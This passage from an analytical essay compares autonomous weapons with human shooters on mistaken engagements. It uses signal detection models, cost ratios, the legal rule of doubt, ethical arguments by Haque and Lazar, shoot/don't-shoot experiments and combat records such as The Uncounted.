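The table of 1,000 contacts holds the human's error rates fixed, but real people's error rates change with the base rate. In laboratory searches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. When the classic experiment cut targets from 50% of trials to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn.

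In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out whether people's sensitivity or their threshold changes when targets are rare. People raised their thresholds substantially, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies found larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias.

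This shift also reduces mistaken engagements. Suppose the hypothetical human reaches a town where only 1% of contacts are fighters and raises the threshold from 1.645 to 2.0. Of 1,000 contacts, the human then attacks 5 fighters and about 23 protected contacts. The machine, whose threshold stays where the engineers set it, attacks 99 protected contacts. That is more than four times as many as the human, compared with twice as many in a test on an even mix of fighters and protected contacts.

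But soldiers might instead lower their threshold as fighters become rarer. Caruso and colleagues found that thresholds rose more when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. In other experiments they cite, people sorted items one at a time without such feedback, and they widened a category to include milder cases as it became rare. Soldiers often never learn whether the person they shot was a fighter, so in a quiet sector they might start to see hostile intent in behaviour they would have ignored during heavy fighting. That would raise their mistaken-engagement rate where civilians are most numerous.

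Where enemies are common, people may shoot too readily. *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task* (Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier simulation in which participants with mock firearms faced actors playing friends and foes. They shot friends far more often when 89% of the figures were foes than when 50% were, but reducing foes to 11% made no further difference. In the paper's own experiment, students had to press a key for one picture of a robot and hold back for another. As the proportion of "press" pictures rose from 50% to 95%, they responded faster and made more wrong presses. Wilson and colleagues think that people who nearly always need to respond do so by default, which is usually correct.

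Students pressing keys are a poor substitute for soldiers deciding whether to kill, so none of these numbers can be used to predict error rates in war. But the experiments are a strong reason to measure the human baseline with the same mix of fighters and civilians that the weapon will encounter. With a machine, someone has to notice when that mix changes and reset the threshold.

### Fewer errors per decision, more errors in total

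The number of mistaken engagements also depends on how many protected contacts a weapon meets, which its error rate doesn't measure. Suppose soldiers meet 1,000 protected contacts and mistakenly attack 5% of them, or 50. A machine with half that error rate that meets 3,000 comparable contacts attacks 2.5% of them, or 75. If each mistake does the same harm, halving the error rate saves lives only if the machine meets fewer than twice as many protected contacts as the soldiers would.

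This calculation holds only if the decisions are comparable. If the machine takes over strikes that soldiers would have carried out anyway, the number of decisions need not grow. More attacks might also shorten a war. But if an army attacks its surest targets first, the additional decisions will involve more doubtful targets, and both the number of attacks and the share that are wrong will rise.

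There is little evidence that autonomy itself increases the number of attacks, and most of it concerns software that proposes targets for people to approve. In The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*, a European general describes moving from ten targets a day to 300 and aiming for 3,000. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) estimates that the United States and Israel together hit about 1,000 targets a day in the first days of the Iran war. Israel had averaged about 478 a day in the first weeks in Gaza in 2023, and the American-led coalition against Islamic State took six months to hit about 3,000 targets.

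Software was probably one cause of this increase. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says humans alone could not have achieved the opening tempo in Iran. But two large air forces were attacking at once, and Israel had prepared a list of thousands of targets before the war. The Economist describes AI's role as limited so far, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it is unclear exactly how American forces used Maven, their main targeting system. Comparing these campaigns cannot isolate the effect of the software, let alone the effect of removing the human who approves each strike.

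A stronger reason to expect more attacks is that software can remove a bottleneck. Airwars cites reporting by the Israeli magazine +972 that, before October 2023, the Israeli air force would have run out of targets of military value at a rate of 100 to 200 attacks a day. An AI system called Habsora then let it identify targets much faster and for much longer. A weapon that needs no human approval for each attack would remove another bottleneck. Some insiders told The Economist that the growing pace already creates an incentive to give computers more latitude to fire.

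The Economist also reports that the new targeting systems are far better at minimising civilian casualties per strike, but it gives no figures. The targeting researcher Craig Jones, quoted by Common Dreams, sees "no evidence that AI lowers civilian deaths or wrongful targeting decisions". Even if casualties per strike fall, the total could rise with more strikes. Airwars warns against estimating the total from the number of targets alone, since population density, the rules for opening fire and the quality of intelligence all affect how many civilians die. An Israeli source told The Economist that the software can help a good intelligence officer reduce harm, but will generate targets for an officer who mainly wants more of them.

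## How sure should a shooter be, given what each error costs?

A shooter needs stronger evidence before firing in a town full of civilians than in a trench full of soldiers. How much stronger depends partly on how bad each kind of error is. The cost ratio, *k*, is the number of missed targets that someone judges to be as bad as one mistaken engagement. Choosing *k* means making a moral judgement about how many escaped fighters are as bad as one dead farmer, which no measurement can settle. Once someone has chosen *k*, they can calculate how sure the shooter should be.

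### From a cost ratio to a rule for firing

Let *q* be the probability that a contact is a lawful target, given all the evidence. Say that a missed target costs 1, a mistaken engagement costs *k*, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the shooter fires, there is a 1 − *q* chance of a mistaken engagement, so the expected cost is *k*(1 − *q*). If the shooter holds fire, the expected cost is *q*. Firing is the cheaper choice when *q* is greater than *k*(1 − *q*), which rearranges to:

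- Fire only if *q* > *k*/(*k* + 1)

If shooting someone who is not a lawful target is exactly as bad as failing to shoot someone who is, the shooter may fire at anyone who is more likely than not to be a lawful target. If it is 10 times as bad, the probability must be above 91%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the probability must be above 99%.

The base rate *p* enters through *q*. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a contact is a lawful target are the odds before looking, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. If 10% of contacts are fighters and *k* is 10, the evidence has to be 90 times as probable from a fighter as from a civilian. In the standard model, the matching threshold is:

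- *t* = d′/2 + ln[*k*(1 − *p*)/*p*]/d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is the point halfway between the two curves. The second term raises the threshold when there are more civilians or mistakes are worse.

The formula can also be used to find the cost ratio that would justify a given threshold. Where 10% of contacts are fighters, the invented human's original threshold of 1.645 means firing at people who have only a 29% chance of being fighters. That makes sense only if killing a civilian is less than half as bad as missing a fighter. The machine's original threshold of 1.28 means firing at people with an 11% chance, which implies that killing a civilian is about an eighth as bad as missing a fighter. A mistaken-engagement rate of 5% or 10% can therefore seem careful but imply a cost ratio that few people would openly defend.

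Someone who thinks the right ratio is 10 would rather never fire than use either shooter at those settings. Over 1,000 contacts, never firing misses all 100 fighters, for a weighted error total of 100. At their original settings, the totals are 486 for the human and 911 for the machine.

### Why a better detector can put civilians at greater risk

Suppose engineers and trainers apply the formula with a cost ratio of 10 and a population that is 10% fighters. The first two columns of figures below show the settings that minimise each shooter's total cost. The last column shows the machine set to the human's threshold.

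| | Human, lowest cost | Machine, lowest cost | Machine at the human's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 3.25 | 3.05 | 3.25 |
| Mistaken-engagement rate | 0.06% | 0.11% | 0.06% |
| Hit rate | 11% | 29% | 23% |
| Cost per 1,000 contacts | 94.6 | 81.2 | 82.5 |

The machine is the better detector and has the lower total cost, but it attacks about twice the share of civilians that the human does. Both shooters fire only when the probability of a lawful target exceeds 91%, so the machine's higher rate is not due to a careless setting.

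The difference comes from how often each shooter becomes that sure. The human's evidence is so blurred that he or she is rarely 91% sure, whether the contact is a fighter or a civilian. The human therefore hardly ever fires, and does only slightly better than a shooter who never fires. The machine has sharper evidence, so it reaches 91% nearly three times as often when the contact is a fighter, and about twice as often when the contact is a civilian who looks very much like one. Of the machine's strikes, 3.4% are wrong, compared with 4.7% of the human's, but the machine makes almost three times as many strikes.

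Further improvement in sensitivity eventually protects civilians. With these weights on the two errors and this base rate, the mistaken-engagement rate at the setting that minimizes total weighted error rises with sensitivity until d′ reaches 3.0. It then falls, but drops below the human's rate only once d′ passes 4.5. The machine's higher rate also depends on fighters being scarce. If half the contacts are fighters, the best settings by the same measure give the machine a mistaken-engagement rate of 1.5% and the human 1.6%, while the machine finds 63% of the fighters and the human 44%.

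A stricter cost ratio widens the gap between the human and the machine. With *k* at 99 and 10% fighters, the human attacks fewer than 1% of fighters and about one civilian in 180,000, while the machine attacks 7% of fighters and one civilian in 27,000. Rates this small come from the far ends of the bell curves, where real evidence may not follow the model, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the figures. For example, a machine that reliably mistook camera tripods for mortars would attack civilians more often than the model predicts.

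An army could avoid the extra risk to civilians by moving the machine from the threshold that minimizes its total cost to the human's threshold. Per 1,000 contacts, the machine would miss about six more fighters and spare half a civilian on average, and the total cost would rise only from 81.2 to 82.5. But this means using a cost ratio of about 16 for the machine and 10 for the human, so the army would need a reason to give a machine's mistakes more weight than a human's, or its missed targets less.

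### What a soldier risks by holding fire

One such reason is Arkin's point that a robot, unlike a soldier, need not protect itself. Missing a target does less harm when the shooter has no life to lose, which raises the cost ratio and therefore the threshold.

An invented case shows the size of the effect. A missed target costs 1, apart from any danger to the shooter, and a civilian's death costs 10. A fighter who is spared has a one-in-ten chance of killing the soldier who spared him, and a soldier's death counts as much as a civilian's. This danger adds 1 to the soldier's cost of missing a target, so his cost ratio is 5 and his required probability is 83%. The machine's ratio stays at 10 and its required probability at 91%. If 10% of the people they face are fighters, the soldier now attacks 0.18% of civilians and 18% of fighters, while the machine attacks 0.11% of civilians and 29% of fighters.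 The machine now does better on both counts, so the odd result in the previous table no longer appears.

The reply is that the shooter is often not the person in danger. If an escort robot fails to stop a gunman, he may kill the truck drivers behind it, and if an air-defence battery ignores an incoming missile, the missile may hit a barracks or a city. If the spared fighter is as likely to kill a comrade or a bystander as he was to kill the soldier, the machine's ratio is also 5, and it attacks 0.28% of civilians, again more than the soldier does. Even losing the machine may matter, because it cannot protect anyone the next day.

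Both arguments are sound, and they apply to different missions. A robot searching an otherwise empty building ahead of its unit can hold its fire even when an armed man shoots at it, but a robot guarding a field hospital cannot always do so. The rule that machines should have higher thresholds than soldiers is therefore too general. Removing the soldier justifies taking only the soldier's own danger out of the calculation, and an army that keeps the old threshold is protecting equipment as if it were a life.

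States already take danger to their troops into account. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that the treaty's rule on doubtful targets does not override a commander's duty to protect their troops, according to the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*. On that reading, a commander with no troops nearby has one less justification for attacking a doubtful target, though the declaration also mentions preserving the military situation.

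### The rule of doubt

Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Taken literally, this would forbid an attack while any doubt remained, which amounts to treating killing a civilian as infinitely worse than sparing a combatant. A shooter could then never fire if the evidence curves for civilians and combatants overlapped.

Almost no one reads the rule as an absolute bar. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue that such a bar would contradict what states have done for as long as the principle of distinction has existed. They add that neither the treaty nor the ICRC's commentary on it specifies how much doubt is too much. The drafting history suggests that the rule had a modest purpose, which was to stop soldiers from shooting first and asking questions afterwards. According to Nasu and Watts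 (2023), in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, the diplomats deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered", partly because several delegations wanted wording that a soldier could understand. Nasu and Watts conclude that the rule was never meant to work like a courtroom presumption, with burdens of proof.

States have since read the rule differently. Britain applies it only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information. Australia's and Denmark's manuals refer to giving people the benefit of the doubt. Norway's manual tells commanders to weigh the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking, which resembles a cost ratio without numbers. Radončić and Stanley-Ryan (2025), in *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt*, describe a stricter manual that protects people until the armed forces are sure they are not civilians.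 Even that manual cites an international tribunal's judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, in which the test was whether the attacker could reasonably have believed that the target was a combatant. Radončić and Stanley-Ryan find general agreement that the rule exists and does not require absolute certainty, but little agreement beyond that.

The United States is not a party to the Protocol, and its position has changed. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, first published in 2015, denied that there was any presumption of civilian status. It argued that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and that enemies might exploit it by hiding among civilians. The second argument has some force for autonomous weapons, because fighters who learned that a machine holds fire when a target's status is unclear would try to obscure their own.

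In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed itself, and the Manual now requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A commander must honestly believe that the target is lawful and may not attack on mere speculation, but may attack despite some doubt. The Manual expressly rejects any "fixed standard of evidence or proof". Reasonableness depends on the circumstances, including the time available and the three factors that a cost ratio compares: the risk to civilians from an error, the risk to friendly forces and the military advantage expected.

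Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, objects that a presumption means little until people know what overcomes it. A jury told to presume a defendant innocent, but not told how much proof a conviction requires, would not know what to do. In *What's In a Presumption?*, Corn (2023) also finds the Manual unclear about a commander who honestly believes something that no reasonable commander would believe. In Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, a military lawyer argues that some doubt almost always exists and that a legal adviser cannot tell a commander how much certainty is enough. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) goes further and argues that the change could endanger both civilians and warfighters.

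The Manual's open wording leaves much to the judgment of the people who apply it. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has since removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams that worked to limit civilian harm. Those decisions can change how much doubt a commander tolerates even if the Manual stays the same.

### Why the law gives no number

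Schmitt (2023), in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack*, argues that the certainty an attacker needs is not fixed, because it depends on what is at stake. An attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, but less when a mistake would do more harm to civilians. This gives lawyers a good reason for refusing to write "91%" into a treaty. The decision rule also implies that the required certainty should vary. The consequences of an error are different for a truck speeding towards a crowded barracks and a man asleep in a farmhouse, so one required probability would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second.

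Schmitt adds that attackers should discount the value of a target by the chance that destroying it will not bring the result they want. The rule can include this discount. If killing a real target would achieve its purpose only half the time, missing that target is half as bad. With a civilian's death still weighted at 10, the required probability that the target is real rises from 91% to 95%.

Schmitt and Schauss write their approach as mathematical formulas, but they warn against treating targeting as a mechanical calculation and let a reasonable commander decide when certainty is sufficient. That works for soldiers, who don't assign percentages to what they see and whose conduct a court can judge afterwards.

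The standard of "reasonable in the circumstances" works less well for an autonomous weapon, because somebody has to turn it into a threshold before launch, either as a number or as a procedure that computes one from circumstances the machine can detect. If the value of the target or the danger to nearby troops changes in a way the designers did not anticipate, the machine will apply the old weighting of the two errors to the new situation. The legal standard still applies to the attack, but the person who has to meet it may be choosing a setting days in advance.

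The decision rule also needs a calibrated probability, meaning that 91% of the contacts scored 0.91 are lawful targets. Software may give that score to a group of contacts when only half of them are lawful targets. A score calibrated on an even mix of fighters and civilians will be too high in a town where fighters are rare.

### Haque's objection to pure balancing

The philosopher and legal scholar Adil Haque uses the term "Balancing Approach" for letting the required certainty vary with military and humanitarian considerations. In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), he argues that this approach would in many situations allow soldiers to intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians, which he considers a fatal defect. Under the decision rule, for example, if missing a particular fighter would be ten times as bad as killing a civilian, *k* is 0.1 and the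 shooter may fire at anyone with more than a 9% chance of being that fighter.

Under Haque's alternative, a soldier may not intentionally kill someone whom the soldier believes to be a civilian, or does not reasonably believe to be a combatant, however much is at stake. Above that minimum, the required certainty varies with how bad each error would be, but killing a person counts as worse than failing to save one. Where a target poses no immediate threat, Haque requires conclusive reason to believe that the person is a combatant, with rare exceptions. Schmitt treats the high value of an enemy commander asleep at home as a reason to tolerate more doubt, whereas Haque treats the lack of an immediate threat as a reason to tolerate almost none.

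A cost ratio can express part of this view. Suppose that every missed fighter goes on to kill one civilian. Counting deaths alone gives a ratio of 1 and a required probability of 50%. Someone who thinks killing is twice as bad as letting die would use a ratio of 2, which raises the requirement to 67%. But a cost ratio alone can't express the minimum, because the required probability will fall below it whenever missing a target would do enough harm. The rule needs a second condition, so that the shooter fires only if the probability exceeds both *k*/(*k* + 1) and a fixed minimum.

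The minimum certainty a shooter needs is disputed. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replaces Haque's standard of reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), partly because relying on beliefs raises conceptual and practical problems. The paper also argues that adding extra weight for killing above that threshold counts the same consideration twice, and that the extra weight matters little when soldiers have special duties to protect each other.

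A probability is easier to apply to an autonomous weapon, because the person who launches it may have no belief about the individual it attacks. But a floor of 50% is low on its own. In the town where 10% of people are fighters, the invented human who fired at everyone more likely than not to be a fighter would attack about 46 fighters and 16 civilians per 1,000 contacts, so about a quarter of the attacks would be on civilians.

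Haque also challenges the decision rule's assumption that the shooter must choose now, on the evidence available. In Haque's view, soldiers must accept as much risk as they need to become sure enough, or hold their fire if they are unwilling to. They must take further precautions unless these would add substantially more risk to the soldiers than they would remove from civilians. This is a demanding standard for machines, because there is little justification for a robot firing from a distance on weak evidence if it can approach a doorway at no risk to any person.

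### Lazar on risky killing

A fixed cost ratio also treats every mistaken engagement as equally bad, which the philosopher Seth Lazar disputes. *Risky Killing* (Lazar 2017) compares two versions of a story in which Allie demolishes a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, the building seemed empty and Allie put the chance that someone was inside at 1%. In the other, Allie heard a voice that might have been a television and put the chance at 80%. Lazar argues that the second killing is itself a graver wrong. Many philosophers would say instead that Allie is more to blame in the second case but that, in light of all the facts, the two killings are equally wrong.

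One argument concerns respect. By going ahead at an 80% risk, Allie shows that sparing an innocent person matters to her at most 1.25 times as much as the profit from the demolition. Someone who goes ahead at a 1% risk could value it 100 times as much as the profit. This resembles the earlier inference of a cost ratio from a threshold for the invented human and machine. The other argument concerns security, which Lazar defines as being safe from wrongful harm without depending on luck. Someone prepared to act at any risk up to 80% leaves other people's survival to luck in far more situations than someone who stops at 1%.

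Lazar extends this to mistakes about who the target is. Allie now sees a man on a roof during a sniper attack and kills him, but he was only holding a camera with a long lens. The killing is worse if Allie thought there was a 20% chance he was the sniper than if Allie had checked with a telescope and thought the chance was 99%. Lazar also holds that, at least in intentional killing, the wrong grows faster and faster as the victim's innocence becomes more likely.

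For Lazar, the probabilities that matter are those the killer sincerely believed, because they reveal the killer's attitude. A machine has no such attitude, so it is natural to look instead at the person who chose its threshold and how reliable that person believed the machine was. But Lazar's argument cannot replace a duty to test weapons, because it implies that an army that honestly trusted a badly tested weapon would show its victims less disrespect than one that knew the weapon's faults, even if both killed the same people.

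On Lazar's view, a wrongful killing is worse the more likely the victim was to be innocent. For a single decision, there is still one probability that the target is legitimate above which firing is better, and some fixed ratio between the harms of the two errors would give the same cut-off. The view makes a difference when someone compares records. Suppose one force makes 100 strikes, each with a 1% chance of hitting a civilian, and another makes two strikes, each with a 50% chance. Each should expect to kill one civilian. A fixed ratio assigns both forces the same expected harm for their mistakes, but on Lazar's view a death in one of the two reckless strikes is a much worse wrong. An assessor who accepts this needs to know how sure the shooter was at each attack, as well as how many attacks were wrong.

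Lazar's argument does not, however, count against the better detector in the earlier example. The human and the machine both fire only when they are at least 91% certain, so both allow at most a 9% chance that the target is innocent. The better detector does double the chance that any given civilian will be attacked. Someone who objects to that wants a limit on the risk each civilian faces, which neither a cost ratio nor a required degree of certainty provides.

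## How often do humans attack the wrong target?

Holding a machine to human error rates requires knowing those rates, and nobody knows them for war. Experiments can measure both kinds of error, but the participants know that nobody will die. Combat records cover real deaths but omit most of the contacts needed to calculate a rate. Someone also has to decide which humans to measure.

### Which human sets the bar

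An army that wants to replace an infantry squad with a machine can compare the two. If the machine would attack more protected people and objects than the squad, the replacement would leave civilians worse off. But using whoever currently does the job as the baseline rewards poor training, because badly trained soldiers set a lower standard for the machine to meet.

Comparing a machine with trained specialists often sets a stricter standard than comparing it with untrained people. In one experiment described below, police officers mistakenly shot about 15% of unarmed figures, while civilians shot about 32%. A machine that mistakenly shot 20% would do better than the civilians but worse than the officers.

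The law of war judges an attack by what a reasonable commander would have believed. This commander is hypothetical, so there is no record of mistakes to count. Reasonable commanders can also be wrong. If all the available information pointed to an enemy position, an attack on it may be lawful even though the people there were farmers. To estimate an error rate, lawyers would have to review a set of attacks, decide which mistakes a reasonable commander could have made, and count only those. That rate would probably be lower than the average soldier's, which includes careless mistakes, but two panels of lawyers might arrive at different rates.

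In many strikes, the shooter doesn't choose the target. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former navy pilot, describes planned attacks on buildings. Teams of analysts and weapons specialists spend days or weeks preparing them, and a senior official approves each target after consulting lawyers. The pilot's main job is to get the weapon to its release point. A machine that took over the whole task would have to match the performance of the whole team.

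Teams can improve through better planning and surveillance, even if no individual member sees better. Larry Lewis, writing in 2018 for CNA, an American research organisation that analyses military operations, gives an example from Afghanistan. From 2009, the NATO-led force there planned its operations with more attention to civilian risk and used surveillance to learn what ordinary life looked like in an area before judging what was suspicious. The available data suggest that civilian casualties fell with no apparent loss of effectiveness in the missions. A machine that matched the force's performance in 2008 might therefore have been below the human standard by 2010.

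### Experiments with armed and unarmed figures

In 1999, four New York police officers shot and killed Amadou Diallo, an unarmed man who had reached into his pocket. *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2002) studied such decisions with a simple video game. Men appeared without warning against backgrounds such as parks and railway stations. Each man held either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone or wallet, and the player had to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". In the first study, 40 students had 0.85 seconds to respond to each of 80 pictures. A second group had 0.63 seconds.

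The scoring made players more willing to shoot. They gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and lost 40 for sparing one. They gained 5 points for sparing an unarmed man and lost 20 for shooting one. Failing to shoot an armed man therefore left a player 50 points worse off than the right choice, while shooting an unarmed man left him 25 points worse off, or half as much. Under these rules, players score more on average if they shoot anyone with more than a one-in-three chance of being armed. The researchers chose the scores to weakly imitate an officer's fear of being killed.

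With 0.63 seconds to respond, the students shot 14% of the unarmed men. Their d′, a measure of sensitivity in telling armed men from unarmed ones, was about 2.5. In the standard signal detection model, a shooter with the same sensitivity who treated shooting an unarmed man as ten times as bad as failing to shoot an armed one would shoot only about 1.5% of the unarmed men, but would also fail to shoot more than a third of the armed men. So the 14% reflects the scoring as well as the students' ability to recognise a gun.

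In *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll, Park and colleagues gave the game to 237 police officers, about half of them from Denver, and 127 Denver residents. They then tested smaller groups at the faster speed. The paper reports d′ and thresholds, which convert to the approximate error rates below. These rates exclude pictures to which players responded too late, about 17% of the total at the faster speed.

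The last two rows come from a more realistic test. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021) followed 24 American soldiers and marines through a close-combat course. Before and after the course, each man cleared a building with a service rifle that fired painful but non-lethal rounds. The building contained an armed attacker, an unarmed person behaving aggressively and a passive unarmed person.

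| People tested | Task | Unarmed people shot | Armed people missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 students | Game, 0.85 seconds | 7% | 3% | Correll and colleagues (2002) |
| 39 students | Game, 0.63 seconds | 14% | 10% | Correll and colleagues (2002) |
| 237 police officers | Game, 0.85 seconds | 4% | 4% | Correll and colleagues (2007) |
| 127 civilians | Game, 0.85 seconds | 6% | 5% | Correll and colleagues (2007) |
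| 31 police officers | Game, 0.63 seconds | 15% | 11% | Correll and colleagues (2007) |
| 45 civilians | Game, 0.63 seconds | 32% | 17% | Correll and colleagues (2007) |
| 24 soldiers and marines | Building, before course | 17% | 0% | Biggs and colleagues |
| The same men | Building, after course | 0% | 0% | Biggs and colleagues |

Time matters as much as training in these results. Officers shot unarmed men nearly four times as often when they had about a fifth of a second less to respond. A tester could therefore make a machine look better or worse than police officers by changing the officers' time limit.

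The 17% in the building test comes from eight shootings in 48 encounters, by seven of the 24 men. None of them shot an unarmed person after the course. But there was no control group, and the men may have improved partly because they had taken the test before.

Soldiers are more likely to shoot at an unarmed figure when most of the figures are armed. In *Examining cognition in action* (Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues, 2025), American soldiers faced 25 armed and five unarmed life-size figures, each visible for one second. They shot at 29% of the unarmed figures at one base and 22% at another. With so few unarmed figures, a soldier could fall into the habit of firing, as did the students who had to press a key for nearly every picture of a robot.

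### What training changes

Training can make people better at distinguishing targets from civilians, not just more cautious. Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015), in *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, linked shootings of civilians to difficulty in stopping a response that had already begun, but not to physical restlessness. Duke Today's *Brain Training May Help Avoid Civilian Casualties* (2015) reports that the researchers had 88 young adults play a shooting game on a Nintendo Wii. One group then did three hour-long sessions of exercises in withholding responses. They afterwards shot fewer civilians and more of the correct targets, while a group that did unrelated exercises shot as many civilians as before. Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?*, found that such training also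 helped police officers firing live ammunition.

Blacker, Pettijohn and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Lethal Force Performance in the Lab*, found that firearms experts shot more accurately than novices on a military simulator but caused no fewer unintended casualties. This seems to conflict with the police officers' better judgement in the video game, but the two results may reflect different kinds of practice. Among the officers, better performance was associated only with practice in searching buildings with live actors, not with hours at the firing range. An army that wants a specialist as its human baseline should therefore choose someone practised in deciding whether to shoot, who may not be its best marksman.

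Even the right kind of experience may not reduce every error. *A Reasonable Officer* describes a realistic scenario in which a man with a knife threatened to harm himself, and a bystander later pointed a phone at the officer. About one officer in five shot the bystander. About one in nine shot the man while he was threatening only himself, and this was more common among officers with more training and longer service. Those officers correctly saw the knife but wrongly decided to shoot. A test based only on whether someone is armed would miss this kind of mistake.

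### From the laboratory to combat

The video-game error rates do not transfer to police work, let alone to war. James, James and Vila (2016), in *The Reverse Racism Effect*, argue that pressing buttons in response to pictures gives limited insight into what officers do in the field. A soldier may be able to take cover, shout a warning or wait, none of which the game allows. These options should reduce mistaken attacks, though exhaustion, smoke and fear should increase them.

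Participants in the experiments also answer a simpler question than the one soldiers face. An armed man may be a civilian, and a fighter can be a lawful target even when unarmed and asleep. Police officers work under stricter rules on lethal force than soldiers do, so when they assess a threat, they are not making the judgement that the law of war requires.

*Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* reports that military personnel became more willing to shoot when it was harder to tell friends from enemies, and hit more of both. Someone who thinks a mistaken engagement is much worse than a missed target should instead become more cautious as the evidence gets worse. If soldiers in combat behave like these participants, their rate of mistaken engagements rises most in conditions where a machine would also struggle to see.

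### Combat records

Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan, according to Lewis. In one case, soldiers took girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a sniper shot at a farmer in a ditch after a firefight. A helicopter crew attacked a convoy carrying women and children because they thought the convoy was about to attack. Soldiers also misidentify each other, and friendly fire accounted for 17% of American casualties in the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war.

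Both figures are shares, though they are easily mistaken for error rates. The first is the share of civilian casualties that had one particular cause, so it would still be half if casualties from every cause doubled. The second depends partly on how many Americans the enemy hit, just as the share of Patriot's shootdowns that were friendly aircraft depended on how many missiles Iraq fired.

Official counts can also be far too low. By late 2017, the American-led coalition against Islamic State had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated 103 strikes in three areas of northern Iraq for *The Uncounted*, which The New York Times Magazine published that November. They visited the sites, interviewed survivors and compared what they learned with satellite images and the coalition's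 records. They found that one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the official rate.

A strike on the right target can still kill civilians nearby. But in about half of the strikes that killed civilians, Khan and Gopal could find no Islamic State target nearby, which would put the share of all strikes that hit the wrong target at around one in ten. The estimate is rough, since fighters may have left no trace and three areas cannot represent a whole air war. Still, the official rate was too low to be useful as a human baseline, because it would hold machines to a standard that humans had not met.

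### Why nobody knows the true rate

A thorough investigation of every strike would establish the share that were wrong, but the mistaken-engagement rate also depends on how many protected contacts the attackers considered and spared. Suppose that ten of 100 strikes hit civilian buildings. If the analysts had looked at 1,000 other civilian buildings and rejected them, the mistaken-engagement rate would be about 1%. If they had rejected 100,000, it would be about 0.01%. Armies keep lists of what they hit, but nobody goes back to establish what the rejected buildings were.

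Missed targets are even harder to count than mistaken attacks. When a patrol lets 50 men through a checkpoint, its records don't show whether any of them were fighters. An army occasionally learns of a miss, such as when a man its soldiers released later attacks them, but these cases are a poor sample because they leave out the fighters who go home or fight elsewhere. Without the rates of both errors, nobody can calculate a soldier's sensitivity or threshold from combat data.

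Some mistakes are also counted as successes. A soldier who mistakes a farmer for a fighter and shoots him dead will report a dead fighter, and the error will stay hidden unless someone investigates. The shooter's memory may also be unreliable. In another exercise on the close-combat course, Biggs and colleagues had the men shoot at each other with non-lethal rounds for about 28 minutes, including breaks. Immediately afterwards, the men estimated on average that the exercise had lasted about 15 minutes and that they had been hit about 26 times, when the true average was 69. The men who had shot unarmed people in the earlier test underestimated the most.

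### Where the mistakes begin

In 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighter pilots mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters. Technology and Society explains that one controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the area, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the F-15s did not know this. One investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the shootdown. Better visual identification might have prevented it, but so might a radio message telling the F-15 pilots about the Black Hawks.

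In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. It meant to destroy a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but the Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and a review failed to catch the error. An autonomous weapon given the same coordinates would also have hit the embassy, unless it could recognise what the building was.

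In other cases, all the evidence supports the same wrong conclusion. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

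Agreement like this can make a shooter too sure. Suppose the figures are initially equally likely to be enemies or friends, and each of three reports is five times as likely if they are enemies. If the reports are independent, together they make it 99% likely that the figures are enemies. If two observers are only repeating the first one's mistake, the probability stays at 83%, the same as with one report. A stricter threshold would not protect anyone from a shooter who counts repeated reports as independent, because the shooter's calculated certainty is too high.

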